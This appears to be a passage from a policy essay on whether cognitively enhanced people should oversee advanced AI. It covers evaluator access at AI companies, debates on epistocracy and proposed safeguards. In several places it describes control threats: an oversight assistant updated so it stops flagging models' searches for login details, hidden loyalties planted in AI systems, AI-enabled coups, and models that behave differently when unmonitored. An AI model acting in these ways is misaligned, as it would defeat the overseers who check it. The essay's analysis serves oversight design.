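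The whole sequence depends on an enhancement strong enough to leave everyone else behind. If scores follow a bell curve and both groups start from the same average, then

share of unenhanced people who outscore the average enhanced person = Φ(−effect size)

| Gain | Effect size | Unenhanced people above the enhanced average |
|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate, recall in rested adults | 0.43 | 33% |
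| Best of ten embryos, at an R² of 0.10 | 0.35 | 36% |
| 30 IQ points | 2 | 2.3% |
| 60 IQ points | 4 | 0.003%, or 1 in 32,000 |

No existing method comes near the gains in the last two rows. A gain of 60 points is close to what Shulman and Bostrom projected for five rounds of embryo selection with nearly complete knowledge of the genetics. Even then, about 1,600 unenhanced people in a country of 50 million adults would score above the enhanced average, and a government could hire some of them as checkers.

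Averages understate the gap between enhanced and unenhanced people on very hard tasks. If only 1% of unenhanced people could follow the model's plan, a gain of 30 IQ points would raise the share to 37% among the enhanced. An effect size of 0.43 would raise it to about 3%, which is a real advantage, but plenty of unenhanced people could still follow the plan.

### The few people who see inside AI companies now

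Even without enhancement, people already have to take a small group's word about the most advanced AI. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic said it wanted to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings, but it can require the team to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

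Outside teams at OpenAI are similarly small. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. The companies' own staff do most of the checking, but the outside teams include most of the people who can look inside the companies and tell the public what they saw. METR is on both companies' lists, so the two sets of checks are less independent than they appear.

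METR's work at Anthropic shows how much outsiders depend on such a team. From August to October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative because, Anthropic said, the details could help other AI developers move faster. Readers can see the conclusion and a list of important evidence that METR could not discuss, but they can't work through the reasoning themselves.

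That is good evidence for the second step, in which others have to take the overseers' word. It also shows that people have to do so today because they lack access to information. A reader who took methylphenidate still could not see the redacted evidence.

A second group with the same access could prevent the third step, in which nobody can tell if the overseers are wrong. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning. A reader who can't judge the evidence can at least learn that two informed groups disagree about it.

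AI companies currently choose their own evaluators. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and notes that an accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit. Gyges is right about METR's authority, but the effect of the social ties is harder to judge. METR has since published an unwelcome conclusion about Anthropic, though friendship could still affect which questions a team thinks to ask.

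### Do equal rights depend on similar ability?

In 2009, the philosopher Daniel Wikler asked whether equal civil liberties depend on people having roughly equal mental ability. Many countries let guardians make financial or medical decisions for some adults with severe intellectual disabilities, on the grounds that these adults cannot make such decisions safely. Much cleverer people might one day argue that everybody else cannot make such decisions safely either.

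One answer is that competence is a threshold. Someone who understands a mortgage well enough may sign one, and people who understand it better have no greater right to do so. But Wikler observed that the threshold depends on how hard a society makes its everyday tasks. If most people were enhanced and redesigned mortgages, taxes and insurance to suit themselves, many people who manage well today would no longer be competent.

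A few dozen enhanced overseers couldn't change everyday life that much, but they could do something similar at work by writing procedures and reports that only they can use. An unenhanced colleague would then seem incompetent at a job that the enhanced overseers had made needlessly difficult.

Allen Buchanan's "Moral Status and Human Enhancement" (2009) addresses the fear that enhanced people would have higher moral status than everyone else. Buchanan argues that people have equal moral status because they can recognise and act on moral reasons. Anyone who can do this has full status, and doing it better does not raise that status. Few people would think, for example, that killing an ordinary person is less wrong than killing Einstein.

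Buchanan's argument is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the enhanced may treat others as lesser beings, but it doesn't settle who should make which decisions. A surgeon and a patient have the same moral status, but only the surgeon should operate. The enhanced could likewise accept everything Buchanan says and still claim control of AI.

### Knowing better and being in charge

Epistocracy is rule by people judged to have more knowledge or better judgement. The philosopher David Estlund set out the argument for it in order to reject it. As Danaher presents it in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the argument starts from the premises that some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and that in any society some people are better at identifying the better ones. The conclusion is that decisions are more likely to be legitimate if those people have most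 or all of the authority.

Estlund accepts that some people know better but denies that this gives them authority. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks in *Democratic Authority* (2008). In his view, people may impose a decision by force only if they can justify the arrangement in terms that every reasonable person could accept, and reasonable people will disagree about who is wise. He adds that a group selected for its education may share biases that do more harm than the education does good, even if nobody can identify those biases in advance.

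Jason Brennan argues the opposite in *Against Democracy* (2016). He thinks people have a right not to be subject to high-stakes political decisions by incompetent voters, just as nobody should have to accept the verdict of a jury that ignored the evidence. In his view, the choice between democracy and epistocracy should depend on which works better. He responds to the worry about a skewed group by arguing that most people vote for what they think is good for the country and not for their own interests, so a knowledgeable electorate need not neglect anyone.

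That reply is weaker for overseers of AI, because goodwill doesn't help people notice what they have never encountered. For example, a well-meaning reviewer in California may still miss bad medical advice in Swahili.

The jury example supports requiring overseers to be competent, but jurors decide only one case, on evidence presented in public, and their authority ends with it. Overseeing AI also involves both factual questions and value judgments. Whether a command would delete a shared database is a factual question, and the person who understands the command should usually decide it. But deciding whether a company should release a model that would help medical research and put many people out of work is partly a matter of weighing the medical benefit against the lost jobs. An enhanced overseer may predict both effects better than anyone else, but everyone affected still has a claim to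 a say in which matters more.

One of Brennan's proposals is a council of people who have passed a demanding test and can block laws but not make them. An overseer's power to stop an AI system is similarly narrow, which makes it safer than a general right to rule, but it still gives overseers bargaining power. If a country's hospitals depend on an AI system, the only people who can certify it could demand major concessions in exchange for their approval.

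Danaher also notes Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's criticism of Estlund that an epistocracy does not require a permanent class of generally superior people. A group may know best only about certain decisions, or only for a limited time. Enhanced overseers would probably start this way, with authority over one kind of technical decision. The danger would grow as more of a society's other decisions came to depend on the technical ones.

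### Enhancing everyone

Danaher's own concern is "algocracy", in which algorithms structure public decisions and limit how far people can take part in them or understand them. He gives the example of Amazon warehouses where software assigns each item to any shelf with space, so a book may sit next to a kettle. Workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the software. Danaher fears that people could likewise know the general purpose of public decisions without understanding how they are made. He argues that this is not enough when a state uses force against its citizens. A person whom an algorithm selects for a tax investigation should be able to examine and challenge the factors that led to it.

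Danaher objects to human review of the algorithm's decisions as a remedy, because few citizens have the expertise to do it and judges would have to rely on experts too. Human review would replace rule by algorithm with rule by the people who can explain it, which would again be epistocracy (rule by the knowledgeable).

Danaher then considers biomedical enhancement for everyone, an idea he had defended in 2013. If the public could process more information and remember more facts, an elite would have less of an advantage. But he concludes that modest enhancement, which takes people up to about the current limits of human ability, would only make them more equal to one another and would not let them follow a system that finds patterns in billions of pieces of data. Radical enhancement might let them follow it by linking their minds to the algorithms, but he doubts that they would still be separate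 individuals with a political voice.

His most promising suggestion is for the law to allow only systems that the most capable people can understand, and for enhancement to bring everyone else closer to their level. He is pessimistic about this because enhancement might arrive too late, the rich might get it first, and people would still have to learn how the systems work.

This plan depends mainly on the legal limit, because without it AI would move beyond the understanding of enhanced people too. If the limit held, society could manage without enhancing everyone, since some unenhanced people would understand the systems and could check each other. Most citizens would not read an audit of an AI system even if they were clever enough, just as most people who can read a company's accounts don't. Wider access to enhancement would mainly increase the number of people able to check the overseers.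 That would be useful, but training more of the people who are already able enough would probably be quicker.

### Sharper minds without better motives

So far, this report has assumed that the enhanced overseers are honest. In "The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement" (2008), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that it would be dangerous to make people cleverer without making them morally better. They reason that great harm is usually easier to do than great good, and that as more people become able to make weapons of mass destruction, the chance grows that one of them will want to use such a weapon. They conclude that cognitive enhancement should not advance faster than moral enhancement, meaning interventions that improve people's motives.

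For a harm that one person can cause alone, the argument depends on numbers. If each person with the ability has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wanting to misuse it, and their motives are unrelated, then

chance that at least one would misuse it = 1 − 0.999^*n*

where *n* is the number of people with the ability. The chance is 0.6% for six people, 9.5% for a hundred and over 99% for five thousand. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration, but it brings out a conflict. Persson and Savulescu's argument favours enhancing few people, while the danger of unchecked power favours enhancing many, so that they can check each other.

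Requiring two people to approve each dangerous action eases the conflict. On the same assumptions, the chance that two randomly chosen overseers are both malicious is one in a million. It would be much higher if overseers could choose their partners or owed their jobs to the same person.

The philosopher John Harris has replied that better thinking is one of the best ways to improve morally, since many prejudices rest on false beliefs. He also objects that a drug that made people unable to act badly would take away a valuable freedom. Elizabeth Fenton added in 2010 that scientists may need cognitive enhancement to discover how to enhance morality, in which case holding back cognitive enhancement would also delay moral enhancement.

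Harris is right about some prejudices. An overseer who learns that an AI system misjudges applicants from one group may well want to correct it. But an overseer who takes a bribe usually knows it is wrong, and more intelligence would mostly help them hide it. Fenton's objection is stronger against a general ban on enhancement than against caution about who controls AI, because a society can fund enhancement research without giving enhanced researchers the final say over anything.

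Moral enhancement is also much less developed than stimulants. Persson and Savulescu mention oxytocin, a hormone that early experiments linked to trust. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues later reported that it could increase favouritism towards a person's own group, and an overseer who felt more loyal to their employer would be worse at the job. Other researchers have struggled to reproduce many oxytocin findings.

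In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) treat motives as a security problem. They use an earlier list of what an effective overseer needs: knowledge of the system and of what an intervention would do, the power to intervene, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. Cognitive enhancement might improve an overseer's knowledge, and a drug that counters fatigue might help with self-control, but neither would improve their intentions. Ditz and colleagues warn that criminals or foreign governments may bribe or threaten overseers, or get their own people hired. If only five people can approve a system, an attacker knows whom to target.

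### Influence from the supplier

An overseer can also come under the influence of whoever makes the enhancement. The amount of influence depends on the method. The developer of an AI assistant can change it overnight, while the maker of a generic pill can't alter tablets it has already sold, and many other factories can make the same pill.

Suppose an AI company provides the assistant that its overseers use to check its models. After an update, the assistant stops flagging the models' attempts to search for login details. The overseers see fewer warnings and reasonably think the models are behaving better. This could happen without anyone planning it, for example if the company was trying to reduce false alarms. The overseers could catch the change by testing the old and new versions on a set of planted errors before accepting the update, but only if the company lets them keep the old version.

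A brain-computer interface would make this problem harder to detect, because its software determines what the user meant. OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs, which hopes to build such a device. Bloomberg reports that backers of the market Merge is entering expect AI to leave people willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. A company that sold both the AI and the means of keeping up with it would profit from making the AI harder to follow.

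Milder forms of dependence already exist. METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic's research, but it used AI models that Anthropic supplied for free, mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's AI therefore helped to assess Anthropic. The company has also given the six embedded evaluators equipment and office space. There is no sign that any of this changed METR's conclusions, and an evaluator working with confidential data may have little choice but to use the company's tools.

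Supplier influence matters more if AI makes it easier to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. AI systems could replace those people. Davidson and his co-authors identify three main dangers: AI systems that are loyal to an institution's leader, loyalties that a developer or hacker has hidden in a system, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

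Enhanced overseers could help with the second danger, because a more capable auditor might find a flaw as subtle as a hidden loyalty. But if the auditor's assistant has the same hidden loyalty, it will steer the auditor away from the evidence. Exclusive access could also extend to the enhancement. A leader who controlled both the strongest AI and the only people able to understand it would face very little resistance, because those people would have to give up their own position to refuse to help.

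An AI assistant that only a company's own staff may use could concentrate power in the same way as a brain implant, and much sooner, so it deserves the closest attention.

### Safeguards, and what each would block

| Safeguard | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Unenhanced people on every panel | The enhanced deciding among themselves |
| Reasons that unenhanced people can check | Everyone else having to take their word |
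| Fixed terms and outside appointments | The enhanced choosing their successors |
| Independent suppliers | A developer influencing its own overseers |
| Public registers | Hidden ties to an employer or supplier |
| A veto for elected bodies | The overseers having the final say |

A mixed panel works only if its unenhanced members are willing to object. They may defer to their enhanced colleagues, much as Shi and colleagues' raters moved towards the AI's answers. The panel therefore needs a rule that no irreversible decision goes ahead until at least one unenhanced member has understood the reasons and agreed. The rule would sometimes block a good plan that only the enhanced members can follow, but that seems acceptable when the plan would change an AI system in a way nobody can undo. The rule is a small-scale version of the legal limit that Danaher suggests.

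The rule pushes the enhanced to find reasons that others can check, and often they can. It may take a remarkable mind to suspect that a model behaves differently when it detects no monitoring, but once someone has found an input that reveals this, any competent engineer can run it and see the result. A judgement that a system is safe is much harder for others to check, because no single demonstration proves that a fault is absent. Checkable reasons therefore protect the public better against false alarms than against false reassurance. To guard against false reassurance, it is safer to have a second team, with a different employer and different tools, look for faults that the first team missed.

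Secrecy can defeat this safeguard even when the reasons are simple. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI partly addresses this by letting Apollo explain publicly what conditions and limits it worked under. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which gives a worried employee a good reason to stay quiet. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these arrangements.

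Fixed terms would stop a small group from holding power indefinitely, as long as someone outside the group makes the appointments. They are easy to apply when the enhancement is a drug or an assistant, because the employer can end access when the job ends. A person with an implant or a genetic enhancement stays enhanced after their term. Former overseers who are still enhanced can usefully check their successors, provided they don't go straight to work for the company they used to oversee. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include disclosure of conflicts and "cool off periods".

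Buying the overseers' enhancement from another company is not enough to make the supply independent. Shi and colleagues found that two AI models from different developers made many of the same mistakes, so overseers also need time to work without any assistant. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially, and the same standard could apply to whoever provides the overseers' enhancement. Funding the enhancement through a levy on all AI developers, paid out by a public body, would meet that standard better than a contract with one of them.

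A public register could list who supplies each oversight team's tools, who pays for them and when they last changed. It should not list which overseers take which drugs, because that would expose private medical information and help blackmailers choose targets. An independent doctor could hold those records instead and publish only how many members of a panel are enhanced. A register is the weakest of these measures on its own because it prevents nothing, but the others are hard to enforce without one.

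An elected body has the best claim to the final say on decisions that depend on values. Its members don't need to understand the AI's work themselves, since they can question rival experts and demand documents. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the material redacted from METR's published findings. A committee could read the evidence in private, which would address the company's concern about helping competitors.

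If politicians could overrule an emergency stop at will, they might restart a dangerous system because an election was near, but if they could never overrule one, the overseers could keep a hospital system shut down to get their way. A reasonable compromise is to let the elected body veto any approval immediately, but lift a stop only after a fixed period and a public hearing with a second technical team. This would not protect anyone from a government that was itself trying to seize power, so courts and opposition parties would need access to the same evidence.

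Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners get their authority from the law, and a bank cannot remove them. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic plans to suggest by 15 December 2026 how governments might fund such evaluators, secure their access and keep them independent. If evaluators gained a legal right to stay, a company could no longer remove them for reaching a conclusion it disliked, whether or not anyone involved was enhanced.
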